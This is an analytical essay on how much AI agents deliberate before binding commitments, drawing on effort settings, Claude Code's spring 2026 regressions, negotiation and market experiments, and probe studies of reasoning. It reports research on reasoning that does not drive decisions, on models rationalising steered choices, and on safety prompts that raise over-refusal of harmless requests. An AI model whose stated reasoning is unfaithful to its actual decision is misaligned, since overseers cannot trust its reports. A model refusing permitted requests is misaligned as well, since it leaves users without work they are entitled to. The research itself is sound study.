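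Operators are more likely to be able to turn thinking off in smaller and cheaper models. They can do so in Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below, and in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna through the "none" setting. A model may still reason in its visible answer when thinking is off. Voice products also tend to be set up for speed. OpenAI's live voice models default to low effort to keep replies quick, according to documentation from MemberJunction, a software platform that uses them. An agent using one of these models to negotiate by telephone would therefore run at low effort unless its operator raised the setting.

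An operator that doesn't set an effort level gets the model's default, which can differ between models. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium effort, while GPT-5.1 defaulted to no reasoning. More recently, Anthropic lowered the default from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, but Fable 5.2 defaults to high. Anthropic warns that a request with no effort level still succeeds after a switch between models with different defaults, and that the change shows up only in cost, latency and results.

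The same named effort level can mean different amounts of thinking. Anthropic recalibrated the levels on Claude Sonnet 5.5, so "high" there does not match "high" on Sonnet 5. Some operators also reach models through a gateway, which passes requests on to several developers. Vercel, which runs one, warns that its shared effort scale can differ from Google's own thinking levels.

### Raising the setting for one decision

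Operators can have an agent use more effort on commitments than on other steps. Fable 5.2 lets them change the effort setting from one message to the next, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a similar feature for raising effort on difficult work and lowering it for routine follow-ups. For example, a factory's agent could compare pumps at medium effort and switch to max before it accepts an offer.

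To have an agent think more before a commitment, the operator's software has to identify in advance which message will lead to one. An agent might receive an offer, look up the stock level and accept, all within one turn. On Anthropic's models, operators cannot switch thinking on or off partway through such a turn. If they try, the system disables thinking for that request without reporting an error, so an operator who wanted extra thinking before the agent accepted could end up with none.

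Some models also let an operator force the use of a particular tool. Anthropic says the response then begins with the tool call and contains no separate thinking. If the tool sends an acceptance, the agent commits without further thinking at that step, though it may have reasoned about the decision earlier. Fable 5.2 rejects requests that force a particular tool.

### Three changes to Claude Code

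Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, became noticeably worse for some users in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces this to three changes, two meant to reduce delay and one to make the agent less wordy.

In February, Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort by default. The model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and it used up tokens. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and it avoided the occasional very long waits. On March 4, Anthropic made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the program.

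Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on April 7, after users said they would rather start with more intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

Anthropic had announced the change. Some users may have read the message and agreed with it, while others may have dismissed it or not connected it with the worse results. Most people did not change the setting, even though the control was visible.

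Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model can refer back to why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make sessions quicker and cheaper to resume by deleting older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting it on every later turn, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was deleted.

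The model kept working, but it became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The bug had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, so users could hardly have identified it themselves. Anthropic released a fix on April 10.

A higher effort setting would not have restored the deleted reasoning. Suppose a purchasing agent works out in the morning that a penalty clause is unacceptable, and the buyer returns to the conversation after lunch. If the agent's reasoning has been deleted and it never wrote down its objection, it may accept the clause. Reasoning can also be lost by design when an operator switches models. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to an older Claude model, the older model receives the messages and tool calls but not Fable's reasoning. An automatic retry can cause such a switch, and the request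 still succeeds.

Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so on April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

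The limit applied to the model's visible text and did not mention thinking, but combined with other changes to the instructions, it still made the coding worse. Such an instruction may also stay in use after the model it was meant for has been replaced. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI now suggests developers revisit requests to "be concise" because GPT-6.2 Astra already writes more concisely.

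All three changes addressed a real nuisance in everyday programming, but none made an exception for consequential steps. The medium default applied to deleting a customer database as well as to renaming a variable. But the complaints were about the general quality of the work, so they do not show that Claude Code took harmful, irreversible actions more often.

Anthropic has since promised broader tests and gradual releases for any change that might make the agent less capable. These should catch a general decline sooner, but they would catch a decline in the quality of binding decisions only if the tests included such decisions. A limited set of tests can easily miss a problem, as the first tests of the brevity instruction did.

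### A negotiating agent chosen for speed

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) faced a similar trade-off when they built an AI to help people bargain. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. One player proposed a trade, the other two accepted or declined, and a completed trade changed the players' holdings for the rest of the game. Players could ask the AI for a recommendation, have it comment on their own plan, or let it act for them without a veto.

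The proposer had 60 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash in simulations but took more than 40 seconds to respond, so the researchers used Flash with a budget of 2,048 thinking tokens, which took 10.55 seconds on average. In simulated games between agents, this version achieved 59.5% of the greatest possible gain from trade, compared with 53.7% for groups of people without AI.

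When a person and an agent share a deadline, less thinking by the agent can give the person more time to think. The faster model left a player who wanted advice about 49 seconds to read it and decide, whereas the stronger one would have left fewer than 20. Zhu and colleagues believe that even the ten-second wait pushed some players to act quickly on their own instead of using the AI's help.

That reason for choosing the faster model is much weaker when the AI acts alone. A 40-second response would usually have fitted within the 60-second turn, and nobody needed the remaining time to review it. Zhu and colleagues used the same model throughout so that they could compare the three kinds of help fairly. A company that did the same in a product would be limiting how much its agent thought when unsupervised to suit the users who supervise it.

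### The case for ordinary defaults

Most of an agent's turns are routine, so slowing all of them by default is a poor way to protect the few that aren't. Suppose an agent takes 50 turns to buy a pump and only the last one binds the buyer. If high effort takes 30 seconds a turn and medium takes 10, using high effort on the 49 routine turns adds about 16 minutes.

| Setting | Total thinking time |
|---|---|
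| High on every turn | 25 minutes |
| Medium on every turn | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| Medium, then high on the last turn | 8 minutes 40 seconds |

These invented figures support the medium default for most of the purchase, but making an exception so the agent thinks harder on the most important turn would add only 20 seconds to the buyer's wait.

Adaptive thinking might by itself make a model think more before it commits. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which offers Claude models, states in *Adaptive thinking* that it "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget. This is plausible, because a fixed cap can cut off a hard problem. But a better average does not show that the model thinks more before binding commitments. AWS says the amount of thinking depends on how complex the request is, and a binding decision can look simple. A seller who writes "Same terms as last time, shall I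 go ahead?" has asked an easy question, even if last time's terms included a price that has since become ruinous. The model would have to recognise the stakes as well as the difficulty.

Some guidance already treats irreversible actions differently from others. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes stopped to ask questions when users expected it to continue, so it offers a prompt telling the model to "bias towards action" except when a step is clearly destructive or irreversible. OpenAI also suggests that the model finish its preparations before asking for approval, so that the user approves a concrete result. This could let a buyer see the completed contract before the agent sends it. But the exception affects when the agent may act without asking, not how long it thinks, and an agent might not regard an ordinary purchase as clearly irreversible.

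Customers disliked the lower default, and Anthropic raised it again after 34 days, so competition can discourage too little thinking as well as too much delay. But programmers were well placed to apply that pressure because they use the agent constantly and often find out quickly when its code fails. A buyer whose agent accepts a bad contract clause might not discover it for months, and might never learn that more thinking would have caught it.

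The operator's incentives can also differ from the buyer's. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, another 5,000 thinking tokens would cost 20 cents. If they prevented a $4,500 loss once in every 1,000 purchases, they would save the buyer an average of $4.50 per purchase. But an operator that charged a flat fee and bore none of the losses would save 20 cents per purchase by omitting the extra thinking. A factory that runs its own purchasing agent pays for both the tokens and the bad contracts, so it has much more reason to raise the thinking budget before the agent signs.

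## How agents negotiate and trade against a clock

A factory may pay for its agent to think longer before signing a deal, but the seller may not wait. If quick agents win most of the deals, buyers will stop using careful ones, however good their decisions are. Researchers have measured how much speed helps in simulated negotiations, markets and games. Very slow agents do badly in these tests, but the fastest rarely do best, and an agent can do much of its thinking before the clock starts.

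### A job offer with a deadline

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of AI agents negotiate the terms of a job. In each pair, the same model played both the hiring manager and the candidate. The agents had to settle seven issues, including salary, start date, location and holiday. Each agent had a private table showing how many points every outcome was worth to it, and could walk away and receive 4,500 points. A deal became final as soon as one agent accepted the other's latest proposal.

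On some issues, one agent's gain is the other's loss. Every possible salary is worth 4,800 points to the two agents together, so they can only argue over how to divide those points. On other issues, both can gain by trading, because the manager cares most about an early start and the candidate about holiday. If they settle on the midpoint for both, each gets 2,600 points from the two issues. If the candidate starts on the earliest date and gets the full ten days of holiday, each gets 4,000. Discovering such trades takes time because the agents have to talk to find them.

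The researchers set limits of 240, 300 and 360 seconds. They told some pairs the limit once, at the start. For other pairs, they also put the time remaining at the top of every message, such as "137 seconds left". The table shows the share of GPT-5.1-chat-latest's negotiations that ended in a deal, out of 100 at each limit. This was the model behind ChatGPT when the experiments began.

| Time limit | Told the limit once | Shown the time left |
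|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All three | 4% | 32% |

The agents could reach agreement. When the researchers limited them to between five and nine messages instead of limiting their time, they closed 98% to 100% of deals, and in the few failures one agent chose to walk away. The comparison is not exact, because a long message counts the same as a short one under a message limit, and counting messages is easier than estimating time. The agents had no clock, so those told the time limit only once had to guess how much time had passed.

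Not knowing the time was only part of the problem. In another version, the researchers replaced the countdown with an identical note on every turn saying that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. The note contained no information about how much time was left, but agents that received it closed even more deals than those with the countdown.

Sehgal and colleagues also tried repeating the total time limit on every turn, which raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's closure rate only from 2.3% to 6.7%. Telling the model to work out the remaining time before each action raised the rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, compared with 23.7% for the countdown in the same batch. But the same instruction slightly lowered the rate for GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that already reasoned at length.

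The urgency note is useful, but its success also points to a risk for buyers. If a short line of text can make an agent much more willing to accept, a seller might get the same effect by writing "this offer is about to expire" in every message, though the researchers did not test this.

### Did hurrying make the deals worse?

The last offer in each negotiation was worth almost the same on average without the countdown (19,476 points to the two GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents combined) as with it (19,454). The best possible package is worth 23,800 points, and the two agents get 9,000 between them if one walks away. With the countdown, the odds that an agent would accept an offer of a given value were more than six times as high. The extra deals therefore seem to have come from agents accepting the kind of offer that other pairs left unanswered.

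This counts against the idea that urgency leads to worse deals, but joint points don't show which side gave way. Suppose a candidate's agent, under time pressure, drops its salary demand from $44,000 to $30,000. It loses 4,800 points and the manager gains 4,800, so the joint total stays the same even though the candidate got a worse deal.

The averages also include last offers that nobody accepted, and Sehgal and colleagues give no payoffs for the urgency note, which had the strongest effect. The joint value of last offers did fall for one model under the countdown. When Qwen3-8B negotiated without reasoning, it dropped from 9,108 points to 6,457, though the closure rate hardly changed.

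People concede more near a deadline, and their agreements cluster there, according to experiments by Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) and a meta-analysis by Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998), among other work cited by Sehgal and colleagues. The same research links time pressure to failed talks and poor outcomes when the parties care only about themselves. Agents without a countdown mostly did not rush to agree near the deadline. The new experiment did not include people, so it is unclear how they would have done if they had also been told the limit once and had no clock.

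It isn't clear that AI agents should copy the human pattern, because a negotiator who settles in the last few seconds makes the binding decision when there is least time to think about it.

### Thinking time and talking time

Whether the hiring experiment is evidence against deliberation depends on how the researchers counted thinking time. To imitate conversation, they deducted time for each message as if someone had spoken it at 150 words a minute. They made no such deduction for thinking tokens, but the clock also ran while the model generated its response, so thinking still used up time at the model's real speed.

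Simulated speech took up most of GPT-5.1-chat-latest's negotiating time. The average negotiation contained 627 words, or about 250 seconds of speech, and the average limit was 300 seconds. When the researchers stopped counting speaking time against the limit, the agents closed 83% of deals within 60 seconds even without a countdown, and nearly all when they had two minutes or more.

The balance between thinking and talking varied widely across models. The table's figures for words, thinking tokens and offer values come from negotiations without a countdown.

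| Model | Thinking tokens per message | Words per message | Deals closed, no countdown | Deals closed, countdown | Joint value of last offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 106 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 18,758 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0 | 48 | 31.3% | 31.7% | 9,108 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1,498 | 99 | 12.3% | 26.7% | 21,032 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 65 | 93 | 4.0% | 32.3% | 19,476 |
| GPT-5 | 1,792 | 141 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 21,515 |
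| GPT-5.1 | 61 | 216 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 19,806 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 0 | 208 | 0% | 0% | 16,364 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 615 | 153 | 0% | 3.7% | 18,540 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 2,555 | 49 | 0% | 3.0% | 19,058 |

Qwen3-8B is the clearest case of an agent losing deals because it spent time thinking. With reasoning on, the agents exchanged an average of 1.9 messages before time ran out, compared with 7.7 with it off, but their last offers were worth about twice as much. Some of that gap may come from incomplete proposals, since agents could leave issues blank. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also made better last offers when it reasoned, which suggests thinking improved the offers but used up the time needed to agree on them.

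Long messages also wasted time. GPT-5.1 used only 61 thinking tokens per message, but its messages were so long that each took 86 seconds of speaking time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote shorter messages when it reasoned first, which cut its speaking time from 83 seconds to 61 and left room for slightly more exchanges. GPT-5-mini thought about 23 times as much as GPT-5.1-chat-latest, but without a countdown it closed three times as many deals.

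Counting the time it would take to speak each message makes sense for an agent that negotiates by telephone. Two agents that exchange text don't have to wait for messages to be read aloud, so the experiment overstates how scarce time is for them. All these models also date from 2025. A current model might think faster or track time better, but it might also think for longer.

### When the first offer wins

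Speed can be an advantage even when there is no deadline. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents shop for customers and other agents sell for businesses. A customer's agent searches for suitable businesses, asks them questions, receives order proposals and pays for the one it chooses. The customers want particular dishes from Mexican restaurants or jobs from building contractors, along with extras such as outdoor seating.

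The researchers score each purchase by how much it benefits the customer:

benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants to eat at a restaurant with live music and the meal usually costs $20, so the value is $40. Paying $18 at a suitable restaurant brings a benefit of $22, but paying $18 at one without live music brings a loss of $18. An agent that orders before asking about the music risks that loss.

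Bansal and colleagues tested whether the order of offers mattered by recording which of three proposals the agents accepted. Every model they tested accepted the first to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did so in some conditions. The agents rarely accepted the third.

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality, based on how often agents chose the first proposal compared with the third. GPT-4.1 falls outside that range, since it chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. More importantly, the paper does not state whether the proposals differed in price or quality. If they were identical, as the businesses were in a related test of search rankings, customers lost nothing by taking the first one. The ratio therefore shows that fast sellers win more often,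 but it does not measure how much quality buyers give up.

To test that trade-off, researchers could improve the later offers by known amounts. Suppose one seller offers pumps at $90 immediately and another replies five seconds later. If the buyer's agent ignores the second seller at $89 and at $80 but waits for $70, then being five seconds faster is worth between $10 and $20 a pump to the first seller.

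Some indirect evidence suggests that the habit does harm. When Bansal and colleagues gave agents 100 search results instead of three, total customer benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents with more results contact more unsuitable businesses, receive poor proposals early and accept them. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in these tests, so more thinking might have reduced the loss.

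The buyers' agents could have waited for other proposals before paying. Sellers gained from replying quickly because the buyers didn't wait. An operator could remove much of this advantage by telling its agent to collect several offers before paying, and a marketplace could also release all the offers at once. Otherwise, a seller's agent that has to reply first to win an order has less time to check a price that the buyer can accept immediately. The bias may be smaller or larger in current models, which are much more capable than those in this experiment.

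### When the clock changes the rankings

Games make it easy to see how slow thinking can hurt an agent, because researchers can run the same game with and without a clock. In a war game described in *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Kimi-K2-Thinking won every match when players took turns and had no time limit. When the game ran in real time, it won 21% of its matches and finished second from last. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, won 23% of its matches in the turn-based game and 73% in real time. The reversal is large, although the percentages are not directly comparable because the two tournaments included different sets of opponents.

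GLM-4.6 did well in both versions, winning 71% of turn-based matches and 75% of real-time ones. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the efficient computer systems that ran it. So an operator can sometimes make an agent faster by improving its hardware and software instead of cutting its reasoning.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, report a similar reversal with more recent models. Their benchmark has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took about 19 seconds to respond, while Jev, a model that scores a fixed list of choices, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six games when the games paused for each response. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

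Even faster responses did not help by themselves. All six models that responded faster than Jev scored lower, and the model with the highest average, 16.62, took 0.82 seconds.

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in a trading simulation. They ran models of different sizes on one day's price data for Nvidia and Amazon shares, giving better prices to agents that responded sooner. They also sped up the models by storing their internal numbers less precisely, which makes mistakes more likely.

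| Model | Response time | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, full precision | 1,302 ms | 17.20% |
| 14 billion, reduced precision | 713 ms | 26.52% |
| 14 billion, further reduced | 623 ms | 12.93% |
| 7 billion, full precision | 619 ms | −3.28% |
| 7 billion, reduced precision | 394 ms | −12.94% |

Responding faster helped the larger model until its decisions got worse, but it made the smaller model lose money faster. The models differ in size and precision, not in how long they reason, so the result is only loosely relevant to deliberation. It does show that even when a faster response earns a better price, a bad trade can lose more money than the speed gains.

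An order for 500 pumps is very different from any of these settings. A seller who takes an hour to prepare a quote is unlikely to care whether the buyer answers in two seconds or 20. The results apply most directly to auctions, trading and any market where agents on both sides respond within seconds.

### Thinking while the clock runs

An agent can avoid choosing between long deliberation and quick action by running two models at once. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built a system called AgileThinker that does this in games. The first model reasons at length about a snapshot of the game. Near the end of each step, the second looks at the latest position, reads the first model's reasoning so far, finished or not, and makes a move.

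In one game of Snake, an agent that only reacted went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three moves later. An agent that only planned spotted the trap but was still thinking about an old position. AgileThinker used the unfinished reasoning to choose a safer apple. Across three games, AgileThinker's average score fell from 0.90 to 0.58 as the researchers increased the time pressure, while the planning agent's fell from 0.92 to 0.05. As they made the games harder, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50 and the reacting agent's from 0.89 to 0.15.

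When Wen and colleagues repeated the test with a real clock, each step lasted six minutes. AgileThinker still did best in all three games, but the test does not show that it could answer a seller within a few seconds.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, instead trained a single model, Qwen3-4B, to decide when to think and when to act. It trained on games that kept moving while it reasoned and gradually got faster. The researchers also added each new position to the model's reasoning as it appeared, so that it didn't plan around cars that had already moved.

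They tested the model on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road, using a version it had not seen in training. At the highest speed, the game advanced after every 50 tokens.

| Training | Lost by acting too late | Lost by a wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed thinking budget for each move | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Live clock | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

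With the fixed budget, the model no longer acted too late, but it made many more wrong moves. Live-clock training let the model think longer when that was worth the delay. Reasoning remained useful even at high speed, since models trained this way matched or beat a version that acted without reasoning. On unfamiliar tasks, the live-clock model earned 83% of the available reward on average across all speeds, compared with 18% for AgileThinker running on the same small model.

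It is less clear whether either method would protect deliberation before a binding commitment. AgileThinker's fast model can make any move, including an irreversible one, before its planner has finished thinking. If the system were buying pumps, it could accept a contract while the planner was still reading the penalty clause. An operator could instead let the fast model answer questions and ask for more time, but allow only the planner to accept an offer. Wen and colleagues do not test this arrangement.

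Live-clock training comes closer, because some moves in Frogger are irreversible and the model learned to avoid most of the fatal ones. But it also learns that waiting can be fatal, since a frog that stays in the road gets hit by a car. In most negotiations, an agent that stays silent only loses the deal, and the hiring agents would still have had an alternative worth 4,500 points. Outside a commitment race, an agent trained on these games might therefore be too reluctant to wait. Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model in two games, so they could not show what it would learn from contracts.

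### Thinking before the talks open

An agent can avoid much of the trade-off by thinking before anyone is waiting for an answer. In the hiring experiment, the seven issues allow 75,000 packages, and an ordinary program could calculate each one's value to the candidate before the talks begin. The candidate's agent could also decide in advance which packages to accept, and would then only need to look up each offer. This is still pre-commitment reasoning, although none of it happens right before the agent accepts.

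Pan and colleagues tested a version of this idea in their games. Between attempts, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried out alternatives in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev's next attempt. One Mario instruction was to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev then played without help. After two rounds, its average score had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, even though GPT-6.1-sol itself scored only 1.51 when playing against the clock. The teaching cost $24.39 in total, and the instructions also raised the average scores of three other models.

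Preparation worked much better when the models tested it. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions after only reading about Jev's failures, Jev averaged 13.08, slightly below its average with no new instructions. When GPT-6.1-sol also tried out its ideas and watched Jev practise them, one round raised the average to 19.35. Pan and colleagues note that this kind of practice needs saved positions or a game that can restart, and irreversible situations may not offer either. A factory can't restart a real negotiation, but its agent could rehearse with a simulated seller and check whether its rules lead it to accept bad contracts.

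Rules made in advance can still be exploited. Suppose the candidate's agent plans to accept no less than 12,000 points at first, no less than 9,000 in the last minute, and anything above 4,500 in the last ten seconds. A manager who knows this will stall and then offer 4,600. The agent could refuse anything below 9,000 throughout, which removes the reason to stall but loses any deal in which the manager can't offer that much.

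Preparation also helps only with the terms the agent anticipated. An agent that has set its highest price, latest delivery date and shortest acceptable warranty can judge an offer on those terms almost instantly. If the seller then adds a clause about who owns the factory's usage data, the agent has to ask for more time, think while the clock runs or let the deal go.

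## Whether required deliberation changes what an agent decides

An agent that meets an unexpected clause can ask for more time, but the time helps only if the agent uses it to reconsider. A deliberation floor can make an agent produce text before it accepts an offer, but the agent might fill the required 2,000 tokens with remarks unrelated to the clause, or write a sensible review when it has in effect already decided. Both are perfunctory compliance, in which the agent completes a required thinking step that has no effect on its decision. A floor can also backfire if the agent reconsiders and makes a worse decision than its first.

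The evidence comes from general knowledge questions, mathematics, safety tests and games, so its bearing on contracts is again an inference.

### Text without reasoning

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied what models write when told not to think, but their methods would work equally well on an agent that has to think. They separate each response into a final answer and any other text, then take three measurements. The first is the share of responses that contain only an answer. The second is how closely the other text relates to the question, scored by a model that compares the meanings of two passages. The third is the share of responses in which the other text contains an actual inference, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. GPT-5.5 judges this without seeing the final answer or knowing which model wrote the text. Five people who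 labelled a sample agreed with its judgments 98.8% of the time on average.

Suppose an agent may spend up to $45,000 and a seller offers 500 pumps at $92 each. "I should consider this offer carefully" contains no inference. "The seller is offering 500 pumps at $92" is relevant but only repeats the offer. "That comes to $46,000, which is over the limit" is an inference, and it takes about a dozen tokens. If the agent were required only to produce a minimum number of tokens, 2,000 tokens of the first kind would meet the requirement, but the calculation alone would not.

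Thinking settings are no better as evidence of deliberation. Lei and colleagues turned thinking off in six models, or down to its lowest setting, and then also told them to answer without reasoning. The table shows how often the responses still contained an inference.

| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, and told not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
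| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

A record of whether an agent had thinking switched on is not enough to establish whether it reasoned. The agent may have reasoned with thinking off, and even with thinking on, a model can skip it or fill it with padding.

Visible reasoning clearly helped on the open-ended questions, which were all mathematics. Telling models not to reason lowered their accuracy on these questions by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers made four of the models begin their responses with the answer, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8% on the open-ended questions and from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes-or-no questions.

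The form of a question can affect how much a model reasons, even when the content stays the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers to ask whether a proposed answer was correct. With thinking off, the share of Qwen3-32B's responses that contained an inference fell from 87% to 37%. An agent's final decision on a contract is usually a yes or a no, which is the form that produced the least reasoning. An operator might get more reasoning from a required deliberation step by asking "What would we owe if delivery were a month late?" than by asking "Are these terms acceptable?"

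### Reasoning after the decision

A model's written reasoning can contain real inferences and still make no difference to its decision. To look for this, researchers train a simple program, called a probe, to predict the model's final decision from its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. If the probe succeeds before the model has written any reasoning, the model may already be leaning strongly towards that decision.

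Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open models that had to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. A probe identified the final decision from the first thinking token alone 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. The reasoning text swung between favouring refusal and favouring compliance in 15% to 34% of cases, but most of these swings had no significant effect on the response.

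The same study comes closest so far to testing a minimum deliberation requirement. Ri and colleagues compared each model's usual decision on thousands of prompts with thinking on and off, and the decision was the same on 70% to 97% of the prompts. Turning thinking on did not improve decisions overall. Three models complied with more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones, and the fourth did the reverse. When the researchers made the models continue reasoning past their natural stopping point, the decisions hardly changed.

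Telling a model what to check for, rather than only giving it more tokens, can make it more cautious without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Ri and colleagues tested several methods of this kind, including one that starts the reasoning with "Let's think about safety first." With Olmo-3-7B-Think, this reduced compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. An agent reminded to look for bad clauses could similarly turn down more good contracts as well as more bad ones.

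Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found early decisions in a setting closer to an agent's work, where two small models chose whether to call a tool. Before the first thinking token, a probe could already predict the choice well. The researchers altered the hidden states to push the models towards the opposite choice. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, and the models often rationalised the new choice in their reasoning. One model, asked to play a song with only a volume control available, had originally explained that it couldn't. After the push, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

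Altering Qwen3-4B's hidden states changed its decisions more often with thinking on than off. In one test, 62% of its decisions changed with thinking and 29% without. The researchers kept altering the hidden states while the model reasoned, so a model that wrote more was also altered more. The difference therefore does not necessarily mean that thinking makes a model more suggestible.

### Harder decisions take real reasoning

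It is fine for a decision to be predictable early if it is easy. If an agent can pay up to $90 a pump and a seller offers the right pump at $80, anyone could predict that the agent will accept. The worry is that an agent will settle a difficult decision before it has worked through the difficulty.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared easier and harder questions. As DeepSeek-R1 reasoned, a probe tried to predict its final answer from the hidden states, and a second model tried to predict it from the text. On general knowledge questions, the answer was predictable from the hidden states almost from the start but became predictable from the text only gradually. The gap between the rates at which the two predictions improved was 0.417. On graduate-level science questions the gap was 0.012, so the answer became predictable from both at about the same pace. Some of the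 reasoning on the science questions was still unnecessary, since stopping once the probe was 80% confident halved the tokens and kept 97% of the performance.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues tracked how a model with 20 billion parameters made decisions as it moved around a grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose one of four moves. Early on, it gave its eventual move a probability of 0.35, not much above the 0.25 of a random guess. It changed its preferred move six times on average and typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. When the text clearly announced a choice, the model had usually settled on it about 500 tokens earlier.

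In this experiment, the reasoning affected the decision. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its move followed that reasoning. Reasoning also made the model's moves more consistent, though not completely, with the knowledge and preferences inferred from its hidden states. In a few cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. An agent might likewise identify a ruinous penalty clause and still accept the contract.

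*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can choose not to act, found that the decision formed even later. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, a probe was hardly more accurate than a prediction based on the input text alone. It could predict the decision almost perfectly only at the very end, when it may have been picking up what the model had just written.

These results suggest that requiring a minimum amount of deliberation would help most when an agent would otherwise decide a hard question with little or no thought. Making an agent think past the point where it would naturally stop would probably help much less, because it has often settled on an answer long before then.

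### A settled decision can still be wrong

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) shows why it would be risky for a developer to treat a settled internal state as a sign that an agent has thought enough. An agent running on Llama-3.1-70B made ten attempts at each of 100 questions that required it to look up facts and combine them. Mehta and Datta compared its hidden states at the fourth step across the ten attempts. They call the similarity of these states "representational commitment", a term unrelated to contracts.

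Attempts with more similar states also tended to be more similar in length. The correlation between state similarity and variability in length was −0.35, and the pattern reappeared in two other models. Much of it arose because attempts that found the same documents had both similar states and similar lengths. The correlation vanished on the harder questions.

Similarity did not show whether the agent was right. It averaged 0.903 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 on questions where the agent kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. An agent that accepts the same contract in all ten attempts could therefore be making the same mistake each time.

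Mehta and Datta also tried to change how the agent settled on a strategy. After the third step, they added either an instruction to commit to one strategy and stick to it, a filler passage of the same length, or nothing.

| Added text | Variability in number of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Filler | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

Mehta and Datta found that the instruction reduced variability by 28% relative to the filler but did not significantly change accuracy. Relative to adding nothing, the reduction was 15%, which was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They advise against general use of the instruction because it could reinforce a mistake.

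The filler was not entirely neutral. It included a statement that there was "no particular urgency" and an instruction to the agent to work at its own pace, which is similar to how a deliberation floor might be politely worded. This wording brought no visible benefit, but the 28% may partly reflect its effect.

### When reasoning leads to a worse choice

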